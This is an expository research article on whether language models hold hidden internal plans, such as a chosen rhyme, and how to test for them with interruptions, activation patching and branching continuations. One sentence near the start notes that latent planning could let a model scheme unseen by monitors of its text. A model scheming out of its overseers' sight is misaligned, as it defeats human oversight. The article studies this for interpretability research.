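# Evidence for internal plans in language model text generation, and how to test for them

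## How a language model writes, and what an internal plan would be

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes the words so far, computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, adds one such piece, and repeats the process with the longer text. This procedure has no explicit planning step, but models still write poems that rhyme and arguments that lead to the right conclusion. Researchers have therefore looked inside them for representations of words that the models have yet to write. An internal plan is a representation of this kind that also helps cause the later text.

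*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) uses rhyme as a test case because the rhyming word comes at a predictable place, but the words just before it do not determine what it will be. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model may have written "His hunger was like a starving" without a planned ending, and only then produced a word that rhymes. Or it may have already represented "rabbit" internally when the line began, and that representation may have influenced the words before it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected the model to write word by word, but after altering its internal state, they concluded that it plans.

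The question also matters in practice, because a model that can plan without writing the plan down could scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*).

### From the text so far to the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, or line breaks. For the couplet, we can safely treat each word as one token and the line break as another. The prefix is all the text the model has been given or has written up to a given point, and it is the model's only input when it produces the next token.

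The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small open model from Google, has 34 layers. The vector at a given token position and layer is called a hidden state. Each layer changes it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, and then a small neural network processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector rather than replacing it.

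Attention is the only channel between positions, so it matters how it works. From the hidden state at each position, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, using matrices that training has fixed. It compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $t$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\mathbf{o}_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,\mathbf{v}_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

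Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The sum stops at $t$, so no position reads from a later one. Each layer runs several such attention heads in parallel.

After its final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "His hunger was like", much of the probability presumably falls on "a". A sampling rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always picks the most probable one. At higher temperatures, the program draws at random, and unlikely tokens have a greater chance of being picked. The program then adds the new token to the prefix and runs the model again.

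*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that step $t$ needs only the newest query, but it needs the keys and values of all the tokens so far, and those of the earlier tokens have not changed. Programs therefore store the keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them on each run. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, put the cache's size in Gemma 3 4B at about 136 kilobytes per token. Midway through the second line, the model can still use results it computed at the line break. If it has a stored plan, later positions would get it from this cache.

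### What the text already fixes

Attention only reads backwards, so the hidden state at a position depends only on the prefix up to that position, as Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) state for models of this type in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) likewise observes that, for a fixed model, the cache is a deterministic function of the tokens. Random sampling affects the hidden states only through the tokens it selects, which are in the text. The hidden states would therefore be the same if a person had typed the tokens that the model wrote.

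The model therefore cannot have planned "rabbit" in one run and "habit" in another while the text in both runs is still identical. Qasim and colleagues tested this by discarding the cache and recomputing its contents at every step. Under greedy decoding, each of six models wrote the same 30 tokens with and without the cache.

Numerical noise is the one qualification. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a prompt can yield different tokens at temperature zero depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. Computers round as they add, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and the order varies with the shape of the batch. These small differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied for first place. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found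 such differences in greedy output across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, but they nearly vanished with 32-bit numbers. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) reports that, in 16-bit arithmetic, runs with and without the cache reliably produce different tokens. This appears to conflict with the result from Qasim and colleagues, but their proof assumes the same order of operations in both runs and their test was short, so both reports may well be right. A rounding error that depends on other users' requests could not store a plan, such as a chosen rhyme, but it can make two runs from the same prefix diverge without any hidden choice.

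Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for practically all parameter settings, two different prompts give different hidden states at the last position, so these states also determine the prompt. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models, though coarse rounding of a model's numbers could create some. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly from the last-layer hidden states of GPT-2, a small model.

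If the hidden state at the line break identifies the whole first line, then in principle it determines everything that follows from that line, including the word that will end the couplet under greedy decoding. It is therefore almost trivially true that the state contains information about that word. Tests for planning should check whether "rabbit" is present in a form that later computation can use, and whether later computation does use it. The first can be true without the second. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from hidden states at the line break in all three model families they studied, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it.

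A stored plan holds no information that the text lacks, and the claim that one exists is a claim about how the computation runs. Similarly, a chess program might work out its next five moves and save them. Anyone with the board position and the program's code could derive the list again, but the program still stores the list and uses it in later steps, and editing it changes how the program plays.

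### Forward and backward planning

Maar and colleagues divide planning into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model creates a representation of the properties of a later goal word at an earlier position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter standard. The representation must cause the model to write a specific later word, at least one token beyond the next, and also cause it to write a context in which that word fits. They require causation because a later word can be predictable from a model's hidden states without being planned. For example, if a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, an observer with access to those states could probably predict many numbers ahead, but no one would call that planning.

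On the stricter standard, forward planning means that an earlier hidden state represents a later word or property and helps cause the model to write it. Backward planning means that the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. In the couplet, forward planning would be a representation of "rabbit" at the line break that leads the model to write "rabbit" as the last word. The model would also be planning backward if that representation led it to write "like a starving", which an animal would naturally follow. If the planned word were "habit", "His hunger was a powerful" would fit better.

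Forward planning can occur without backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would have come next in any case, so the goal did not affect the word in between. Backward planning can be as small as the choice of an article. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that represents "accountant" may write "an" rather than "a" because of that representation.

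A model can also write its plan down. Many current models produce reasoning before they answer, and for the couplet this reasoning might include a note to end on "rabbit". Maar and colleagues call written planning explicit and hidden planning implicit; Hanna and Ameisen call them verbalised and latent. The note becomes part of the prefix, as a user's instruction would. The model still needs some internal computation to act on the note, but its success in doing so is weak evidence that it formed a goal earlier and kept it internally, because it could read the goal from the note each time.

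### Four hypotheses, halfway through the second line

Suppose the prefix now ends in "His hunger was like" and the model is computing the next token. At least four accounts of this computation are possible.

On the first account, the model has a stored plan that it can revise. At the line break, its layers compute "rabbit", and a hidden state there holds the result. At "like", attention heads read the keys and values from the line break, which carry information about "rabbit", and this raises the probability of "a" and, one step later, of "starving". If something disrupts the plan, such as an unlikely sampled word or a user interrupting to ask for "habit", later positions form a new goal. The old goal stays in the cache unchanged, because the hidden state at the line break depends only on the text up to that point. Revising the plan therefore means that later positions either ignore the old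 goal or outweigh its influence.

A stored plan that cannot be revised would look the same at "like" as one that can, as long as nothing disturbs the line. If something did, the attention heads would keep reading "rabbit", and the model would steer the line toward it regardless of what the words in between now called for. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes this sort of commitment in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The model commits in its early layers, particular attention heads sustain the commitment, and no later layer corrects it even when it is wrong. However, a July 2026 correction states that the interventions worked at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the output, and that the same intervention at the line break had no effect. The result therefore supports commitment across the layers at one position, which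 is a much weaker claim than that the model fixes a rhyme at the line break and keeps it through seven words.

On the third account, the plan is recomputed. At "like", the layers work out "rabbit" from the earlier text, where "grab it" gives the sound and "carrot" the subject, and "rabbit" in turn favours "a". They repeat this at the next token. The goal exists at every step and can shape the words in between, so backward planning is possible, but the model does not rely on an earlier hidden state that already held the goal. Such a model might keep "rabbit" to the end because the text still favours it, or switch to "habit" as soon as new words favour that instead. Recomputed and stored plans are not sharply distinct. Even a recomputing model gets at "grab it" through earlier hidden states, because attention offers no other route, and a model could also store the rhyme sound but work out the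 particular word afresh each time.

If the model improvises word by word, it does not yet represent "rabbit" when it reaches "like". Its hidden states represent a comparison that has begun, and grammar favours "a" as the next word. "Starving" follows because the line is about hunger. The model combines what rhymes with "grab it" and what could plausibly be starving near a carrot only when the end of the line is due. Anthropic's researchers had guessed beforehand that the model worked roughly this way, with one path for sense and another for rhyme that meet at the last word. An improvising model would sometimes reach a point where no rhyme makes sense, but this need not happen often, since many half-written lines can still end in a sensible rhyme.

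All four hypotheses could produce this couplet. They differ in which earlier results a later step depends on, regardless of where the hardware stores them. Running a model without a cache, as Qasim and colleagues did, therefore doesn't distinguish a stored plan from a recomputed one. The model recomputes the hidden state at the line break, including any representation of "rabbit" in it, and the computation at "like" still uses that state.

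### Why next-token training leaves room for plans

Training scores a model only on the next token, but it does not follow that nothing pushes the model to prepare for later tokens. The training objective alone therefore does not rule out internal plans.

In training, the model processes a whole passage at once and receives a loss at every position, which is larger the less probability it gave to the token that really came next. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, work out where the resulting corrections go. Write $\ell_j$ for the expected loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ for the model's weights as it uses them at position $i$. The weights are the same everywhere, so the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts them, is a double sum:

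$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ carry the error from a later prediction back to an earlier position. If the training text contains this couplet, the loss on "rabbit" depends on what attention retrieved from the line break, so training also adjusts the weights according to how the model used them there. Training will strengthen a representation at the line break that makes "rabbit" easier to predict seven words later, even if it doesn't help predict "His".

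Preparing early lets a model spread its computation across positions. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented task in which the correct output is sometimes the sum of a sine function of each of the ten previous inputs. A model that computes one sine at each position only has to add them up later, while a model that leaves everything to the end has to compute all ten within a single layer. Preparing early does not allow a longer chain of computation, because a position at a given layer receives information from other positions only at that same layer. Any path from the first line to "rabbit" therefore passes through the full stack of layers at most once, unless it goes through words already written.

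They call such preparation pre-caching. Under the rival explanation, which they call breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to be useful later, so the model doesn't trade current accuracy for later accuracy. They trained models with the $j>i$ terms removed and found mostly breadcrumbs in small language models and more pre-caching in larger ones.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another route. Since every position uses the same weights, a feature that training builds because it is useful at one position will also appear at positions where it is not. They traced this in a model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents even squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. For these squares, the contribution of the training signal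 from the immediate next move was indistinguishable from zero, while the signal from later moves and the sharing of weights both contributed. For ordinary text, their results favour breadcrumbs. In Gemma 2 2B, the features most useful for predicting tokens further ahead tended to be those that act on the very next token. This result is an average over general text, most of which does not rhyme, and it does not show what a larger model does at the end of a line of verse.

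Some critics also object that a model can't do principled reasoning because it spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. Maar and colleagues answer that simple, heuristic planning may need very little computation, and that people plan ahead when they speak even though their planning capacity is also limited. The fixed amount does restrict how elaborate a plan could be, but finding a rhyme for "grab it" is a simple task. How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained small models on next-token prediction and measured how strongly their computation before the first output token was related to each token that followed. In text generated from a formal grammar, the relation held mainly for the next few tokens. When the task was to find a path through a graph, where an early wrong turn makes the rest of the path wrong,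 the relation stayed comparatively strong for later steps.

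## Why following a changed instruction does not show that there was no plan

Suppose a user stops the model after "His hunger was like" and asks for a line that ends in "habit" instead, and the model continues with "an unbreakable habit". The model could have planned "rabbit" and stored that plan, and still have written "habit" when asked. Its compliance is good evidence against a plan that it cannot revise, but almost no evidence for or against the other three hypotheses.

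### How a new instruction reaches the model

A language model has no separate channel for interruptions. The program that runs it stops generating, inserts the new instruction into the text, and runs the model on the result. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, write this as two stages, for models that reason in writing before they answer. First the model receives a query $q$ and writes its reasoning up to some cut-off point $X$. Then it receives the query, the unfinished reasoning $r_{:X}$ and the update $u$ together, and writes the rest of the reasoning $r'_{X:}$ and an answer $a'$:

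$$M(q)\mapsto r_{:X},\qquad M(q,\,r_{:X},\,u)\mapsto (r'_{X:},\,a')$$

The update can go inside the model's unfinished text or follow it as a new user message. Some chat programs instead discard the unfinished text and start again, which doesn't test an interrupted plan because it also discards anything the model computed while writing that text.

In the couplet, the prefix now contains the original request with the first line, the unfinished second line, and the request for "habit". Any goal held at the line break is still there, and what can change is how much later positions take from it. Let $O$ be the positions of the original request and first line, $P$ those of the unfinished line, and $N$ those of the new request and anything after it. The output of an attention head at position $t$ is then a sum of three parts:

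$$\mathbf{o}_t=\sum_{j\in O}\alpha_{tj}\mathbf{v}_j+\sum_{j\in P}\alpha_{tj}\mathbf{v}_j+\sum_{j\in N}\alpha_{tj}\mathbf{v}_j$$

A head's attention weights sum to one, so any weight on the new request reduces the weight on the older text. The weights also depend on the query at $t$, and above the first layer, the hidden state that produces this query may already contain information about the new request. A head that would have read "rabbit" from the line break can therefore read "habit" from the request instead, at the next token.

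### The argument from compliance

The argument that compliance rules out a plan has some force. Suppose a hidden state at the line break represents "rabbit" and helps determine the words that follow. If the user then interrupts and asks for "habit", that state is still there and should still favor "rabbit". The model might write "rabbit" anyway, continue toward it for a few words before switching, or use a word like "furry" that only suits an animal. The plan's influence should be easiest to notice when it conflicts with the new instruction, so if researchers interrupt many couplets at many points and see none of these effects, the model looks much like one that had no plan.

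The philosophy of action seems to support this too. Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, calls resistance to reconsideration "a defining feature of intention". He reasons that people make plans to settle questions in advance, and a plan they reconsidered at every step would settle nothing. If that is right, a model that switches without any resistance has nothing that should be called a plan, even a flexible one.

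A plan can influence the text without doing so whatever else the prefix contains. Training on text in which people change their minds and others go along with it would presumably favour attention heads that read an old goal only when nothing newer overrides it.

Three of the four hypotheses therefore predict that the model will switch. If the model stores a plan it can revise, it will revise the plan to fit the new request. If it recomputes its plan, it will do so from a prefix that includes the request. If it improvises, it has no plan to revise. Only the hypothesis that the model stores a plan it cannot revise predicts that it will go on to "rabbit".

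The expectation of a delay also comes from how people behave. A person who has to change a plan in the middle of a sentence may pause to think. The model passes every token through the same number of layers, so a hard change of plan takes no longer per token than an easy one. It also processes the whole new request before it writes another word of the poem. If the request is twenty tokens long, the model has twenty positions at which it could work out a new ending and replace its stored plan, and the line would show no trace of the change.

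### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule makes it easier to see how little compliance can do. For each hypothesis $H_i$, multiply its prior probability by the probability of compliance if it is true, and divide by the sum over all four:

$$P(H_i\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_k P(C\mid H_k)\,P(H_k)}$$

All the numbers below are invented. In this example, the three flexible hypotheses share most of the prior probability equally, and each makes compliance very likely.

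| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of compliance | Posterior after compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisable stored plan | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Recomputed plan | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Improvisation | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Unrevisable stored plan | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first three products are 0.285 each and the last is 0.01, so the sum is 0.865. Compliance nearly rules out the unrevisable plan and raises the probability of the other three hypotheses equally. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the model improvises should now think it is 33%, which is too small a change to show that there was no plan.

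Even a revisable plan might sometimes interfere with following the new instruction, so 0.95 may be too high a probability of compliance. If we use 0.80 instead, the posterior probability of a revisable stored plan falls to 0.29, with 0.35 for recomputing and 0.35 for improvising. A single observation would bring it down to 0.05 only if a revisable plan complied about 10% of the time, which would make it as rigid as the plan we were calling unrevisable.

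Repetition helps this reply somewhat. If a model with a revisable stored plan would comply at a rate of 0.80 and an improvising model at 0.95, then compliance in all of twenty independent couplets would lower the odds of a revisable stored plan against improvisation from even to about 3 to 100. But this works only if the two rates differ and we have some idea by how much. If they were equal, a thousand couplets would leave the odds unchanged. The argument from compliance therefore needs a reason, separate from the compliance itself, to think that stored plans resist change in language models.

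### Planners that change course

Bratman's work gives less support to the inference that a model had no plan if it follows a changed instruction than the phrase about a defining feature suggests. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent that does not have time to think everything through. Once the agent has a plan, a filter discards options that conflict with it before the agent spends effort weighing them. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets a conflicting option through when it meets certain conditions. The design includes the override because a rational agent's plans must not have "irrevocable control" over what it does later. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) goes further and specifies an agent's commitment to a goal by the conditions under which it can drop the goal. On an account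 like that, dropping a goal in the right circumstances is part of having been committed to it.

Bratman's examples show when it makes sense to keep to a plan. A man has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and at the door he finds that the tickets cost more than he expected. It may be sensible for him to go in without reconsidering, even if he would have chosen the concert had he known the price from the start, because reconsidering takes time and he may have arranged other things around the evening. But if he learns that he can't get in at all, he has to reconsider. An explicit request to end on "habit" is much more like being unable to get in than like finding a higher price, so a planner of Bratman's kind would switch too.

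The resistance also depends on how much computation deliberation takes. Cariani points out in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that an agent with ample computation for its task doesn't need a filter to protect its plans, because it could deliberate from scratch every time. Finding another rhyme for "grab it" takes little computation, so a model that stores one gains little by protecting it.

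This suggests that a direct order is the wrong kind of interruption for testing whether a plan is stable. A weak hint would be better, such as a passing remark that the poem is about bad habits. If the hint changes the rhyme when it comes with the original request but not when it comes halfway through the line, the model has become less flexible in between. The cause might be the half-written line rather than a plan, so this comparison alone can't show that a plan is stable.

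People also abandon plans while speaking. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 self-corrections by Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots. In his theory, a speaker constructs a message, then finds the words and sounds for it, and checks the result against what was intended. Some of that checking happens before the speaker can hear any error. The chapter *Monitoring and Control* gives the example of someone who says "v- horizontal", dropping "vertical" after one sound, which is too fast for a correction that relies on hearing. The speaker was therefore already preparing to say "vertical" before replacing it.

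Most of the repairs Levelt studied fix a wrong word or make a vague one more precise. In ten of them (1%), the speaker replaced the message itself, which is the closest match to a changed instruction. One speaker began "We go straight on or" and started over with "We come in via red". This change does not show that the speaker had no plan for the first sentence.

Levelt found that speakers stop as soon as they notice the trouble, in about a fifth of a second or less, and often in the middle of a phrase. In 25% of the repairs, they went on for at least a syllable past the problem word. Levelt tested whether they did so to finish the phrase, which would resemble the resistance that the argument from compliance requires, with an old plan continuing after it should have ended. If so, they should have stopped at phrase boundaries more often than speakers who stopped immediately, but they did so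 less often (66% against 74%). He concluded that speakers who stopped late had mostly noticed late, though they do tend to finish a word that is itself correct. So even in people, a delay may reflect when the speaker noticed the problem rather than how firmly the plan was in place.

A speaker who had planned the old sentence may also switch to a new one without pausing. *Error Monitoring in Speech Production* (2001) turns Levelt's theory into a computational model in which the speaker plans the interruption and the repair in parallel, so the replacement may be partly ready by the time the old sentence stops.

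In receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, a controller measures the current state of a system, such as a chemical plant, and computes the best sequence of actions for a fixed number of steps ahead. It carries out only the first action, observes the result, and computes a new sequence. The controller always has an explicit plan that engineers can inspect, but if the operator changes the target, the next sequence aims at the new target. If we required a planner to resist changed instructions, we would wrongly conclude that this controller does not plan.

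The same controller can store its plan or recompute it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that successive problems share most of their horizon, so the previous solution is a natural place to start the next search. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) tests this on a system that planned 40 steps ahead and ran for 60 steps. At each step, the solver found the plan once from scratch and once starting from the previous step's plan. It needed a median of 13 iterations from scratch and 3 from the previous plan. Both methods solved the same problem each time, so they should arrive at the same action to within the solver's precision.

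An observer who saw only the actions could not tell which controller had kept its plan. The controllers differ in how much computation they do, but this difference would not be visible in a language model that spends the same computation on every token.

*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) describes a reasoning network that is closer to a language model. The network solves grid puzzles by updating its hidden states many times before it answers. A slow part of the network issues a subgoal, which is a direction in the space of hidden states. The subgoal biases every update of a fast part for $P$ steps, and then a new subgoal replaces it. The network is therefore designed both to store a plan and to revise it.

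With a new subgoal at every step, the training loss was 1.674, worse than the 1.640 without subgoals. With $P=3$ it was 1.544, and it stayed below 1.6 up to $P=8$. Chadha concludes that subgoals help only if they persist. The evidence for this is weak. Over five training runs, the mean loss at $P=3$ was 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045, so the average gain over no subgoals is about one standard deviation. These losses all come from the training puzzles, and on a second set of puzzles the gain was 0.008. Whether or not persistence helps, the network can hold a subgoal for three steps and then drop it.

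The design also shows what a delay would look like. Suppose the puzzle changed just after the network had issued a subgoal with $P=3$. The fast part reads the puzzle directly, so it would start to respond at once, but the old subgoal would still bias it. Until the three steps were over, the network would mostly follow the new puzzle but lean towards the old goal. Chadha did not test this, because the puzzles do not change while the network works on them.

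### When the model does not switch

A failure to comply does not necessarily show that there was a plan, either. In the worked example, if the model writes "rabbit" despite the new request, the probability of an unrevisable plan rises from 0.10 to 0.67. But this result assumes that the model would almost always comply under the other three hypotheses, which is reasonable only when the text leaves it free to do so.

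If the interruption comes two words later, the line reads "His hunger was like a starving" when the user asks for "habit". "Starving habit" makes little sense, while "starving rabbit" follows easily, so even a model that improvises word by word with no goal might well write "rabbit". If all three flexible hypotheses now predict compliance with probability 0.40, a failure to switch raises the probability of the unrevisable plan only from 0.10 to 0.14, which makes it much weaker evidence than the same failure after "like", where it looked decisive.

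The old instruction is also still in the prefix. A model that gives it too much weight, or that treats the new one as a mistake, will keep following the old one without having stored a plan. In Bratman's architecture, too, an agent can reconsider its plan and decide to keep it, so keeping a plan doesn't show that the agent can't revise it.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics and programming tasks can fall by up to 60% when an update arrives late in the reasoning. By then the model has much more old text to follow, and any stored plan has had longer to shape that text, so we can't tell from the drop in accuracy whether the old text or a stored plan caused it.

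Apparent compliance also needs to be compared with what the model does when the instruction doesn't change. A couplet that begins with "grab it" might have ended in "habit" without any interruption, so researchers would need to know how often the model writes "habit" when nobody asks for it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tests agents that carry out tasks on websites, makes this comparison by running the same tasks without the update and scoring them against the changed goal. These runs already scored fairly well when the change was a retraction.

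### Delay, intrusions and the hidden states behind them

Whether the model eventually complies is too coarse a measure. The words it writes between the request and the new ending may be more useful, because a stored plan would influence them even as the new request takes over. That influence could cause a delay or an intrusion. A delay is the number of tokens the model writes before it switches to the new goal. For example, after the user asks for "habit", the model might first write one or two more words that fit "rabbit" better, such as "a hungry". An intrusion is a trace of the old goal after the switch, such as a habit that "hops".

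Neither requires a stored plan. The first line mentions a carrot and the second mentions hunger, and those words are enough to make an animal a likely continuation for a model with no plan. Levelt's speakers also carried structure over from the sentence they had dropped. One said "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue", repeating "from ... again to" in the correction. A language model has the abandoned words in its prefix and could copy their structure directly.

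The delay would be stronger evidence of planning if it depended on a word that the model had not yet written. *Halting in Single Word Production* reports such an effect in people. Speakers naming pictures found it harder to stop when the stop signal sounded like the picture's name, but similarity in meaning made no difference. A comparable test could measure whether a model is slower to switch from "rabbit" to another word when the two are similar. Even then, a model that recomputes its goal would have "rabbit" available at each step, so the effect would be evidence of planning but not specifically of a stored plan.

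To show that a delay or an intrusion comes from a stored plan, researchers have to keep the text fixed and change a hidden state. They could use activation patching to replace the hidden state at the line break with one from another run, whose first line leads to a different ending. Every word in the prefix stays the same, including "carrot" and the request for "habit". If the intrusions now suit the other ending, later positions were using the old goal stored at the line break. If they still suit a rabbit, they come from somewhere else, perhaps from the words themselves or from another position that also holds the plan.

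If the model stores a plan that it can revise, the patch should change the delay or the intrusions, but the line should still end in "habit". If it stores a plan that it can't revise, the line would end in "rabbit" without the patch, despite the request, and the patch should change that last word. If the model recomputes its goal or improvises, replacing a goal at the line break should make little difference, provided that the patch leaves the information about the first line's sound and subject intact. Distinguishing recomputation from improvisation requires another edit at the current token, because only a recomputing model has a goal there that shapes the next word.

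All of this applies only when there is some delay or intrusion to explain, and a model with a stored plan that it can revise could switch without either. Researchers would then have to make the same edits in an uninterrupted line, where a plan for "rabbit" would still affect the model's choice of words.

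## Testing for hidden choices by branching the same text

In a branching test, researchers stop the model partway through an answer, let it continue many times from the same prefix, and count how the continuations end. Unlike an interruption, this adds no words to the prefix that could themselves change the output. The hidden states up to the stopping point depend only on the prefix, so they are identical in every branch. If some branches end in "rabbit" and others in "habit", the difference must come from the tokens drawn at random after the stopping point.

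### Counting where the continuations end

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, turned this into a general method. They first let the model write one complete answer, the base path. Then, at each position $t$ in that answer, they listed up to ten tokens that the model might have written there, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. They added each token to the unchanged text before it and sampled 30 continuations. A second language model extracted the final answer from each continuation.

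Let $x_{<t}$ be the text before position $t$, and let $n_{t,w}(y)$ be the number of continuations, out of $S$, that reach outcome $y$ after the token $w$. The outcome distribution at $t$ is then

$$D_t(y)=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\,\frac{n_{t,w}(y)}{S}$$

with the probabilities of the listed tokens scaled to sum to one. The 2024 version also weights each continuation by its probability, but a plain count is enough, because sampling already produces probable continuations more often.

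Here is an example with invented numbers. After "His hunger was like", the model writes "a" with probability 0.8 and "an" with probability 0.2. Of 30 continuations after "a", 24 end in "rabbit", 3 in "habit" and 3 in something else. Of 30 continuations after "an", 3 end in "rabbit", 24 in "habit" and 3 in something else. Before the model writes the article, the probability of ending in "rabbit" is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the probability of ending in "habit" is 0.24. After the article, the probability of "rabbit" is 0.80 if the model wrote "a" and 0.10 if it wrote "an".

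Repeating this at every position gives a line for each outcome, and researchers look for places where the lines jump. In the example, the article accounts for the whole jump.

### Forks in GPT-3.5 and in newer models

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, now several generations old, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress by her date of birth. During the first part of the answer, the continuations most often led to the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia", and from then on the continuations converged on the wrong answer, Mia Sara.

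A statistical model that detects such jumps automatically found at least one in 63% of answers when the task was to join the last letters of four names, and in none when the task was to track a coin flip. The figure for short stories was 7%, but the prompt supplied two possible endings and required one of them, so this is little evidence of how often jumps occur in stories that a language model ends freely.

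Some forks came at tokens that seem unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such forks may mean the model does not plan its answer and effectively decides the outcome as it samples each token. They give the example of a person who says "hole" by mistake when starting a story about a hotel. The person is unlikely to change the story to fit the hole, but a language model might.

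Even a model with a revisable plan for a hotel story could change the story once the sampling rule had picked "hole". The fork therefore shows that the old outcome was not yet fixed, but it doesn't rule out that the model had a goal before the fork.

Some apparent forks may also be sampling noise. With 30 continuations and a true share of one half, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a plot of $D_t$ will wobble even if nothing changes. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured this on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. They drew 200 continuations for each possible token, and 1,000 for two of the questions. The lines became smooth almost everywhere, except for sharp jumps at a few positions. The error shrank in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of continuations, as it should if the wobble is only sampling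 noise.

This also led to an estimator that needs fewer continuations. It first identifies likely jumps, then pools the counts from neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, the pooled estimate was about as accurate as raw counts from 100. But pooling was slightly worse than raw counts at the largest jumps, which matter most in a search for hidden choices. The estimator's 90% intervals also contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it.

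Branching takes a lot of computation for long reasoning, where the original method used about a million tokens per answer. A couplet takes much less because its second line has about seven words, so researchers can sample a thousand continuations at each word and skip the pooling.

### Commitment points

Some 2026 papers look for the point after which the outcome stops changing, rather than for forks, where it changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents that choose between moving left, right, up and down. At many points in an agent's reasoning, a program appends a fixed phrase that forces an answer and records which move the model then prefers. The paper defines commitment as the earliest of these points after which the preferred move never changes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes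 between whether a model can already give the right answer to a sum and whether it would still give that answer at every later point.

Even a model without a plan will eventually commit in this sense, because at some point the text leaves only one reasonable answer.

Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, look for commitment without branching. They take one answer per question and measure the model's uncertainty at each token, for example how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A simple classifier uses the first 128, 256 or more tokens to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. If the classifier does better with an early part of the reasoning than with all of it, they call the length that predicts best the commitment point and infer that the model had committed to a wrong path. They report this pattern in 14 of 23 combinations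 of model and test set, and classify the other nine as persistent uncertainty, where the model never settles and the full reasoning is needed to predict failure.

The evidence for a commitment point is thin. On a score with a maximum of 1, the early part of the reasoning beat the full reasoning by a pooled 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020). This estimate is probably too high, because they pooled only the best of several lengths from each combination. They also report that all 14 committed combinations show a gain, as predicted, but a combination counted as committed only if it showed a gain.

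Even if the peak is real, it could come from dilution, since many of the classifier's inputs are averages and adding hundreds of uninformative tokens weakens the signal in an average. The peak is also measured over a whole test set, so it doesn't show when the model settled on an answer to any particular question.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) adds a control by comparing continuing from a prefix with starting again from the question, using the same total number of tokens. A fresh start failed to match the value of the partial reasoning in only 1 of 178 cases. The paper concludes that the states marked by sharp transitions are almost always reachable from scratch with the same number of tokens. If so, a sudden rise in confidence may reflect how hard the problem is more than anything specific to that line of reasoning.

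### Hangman with forked dialogues

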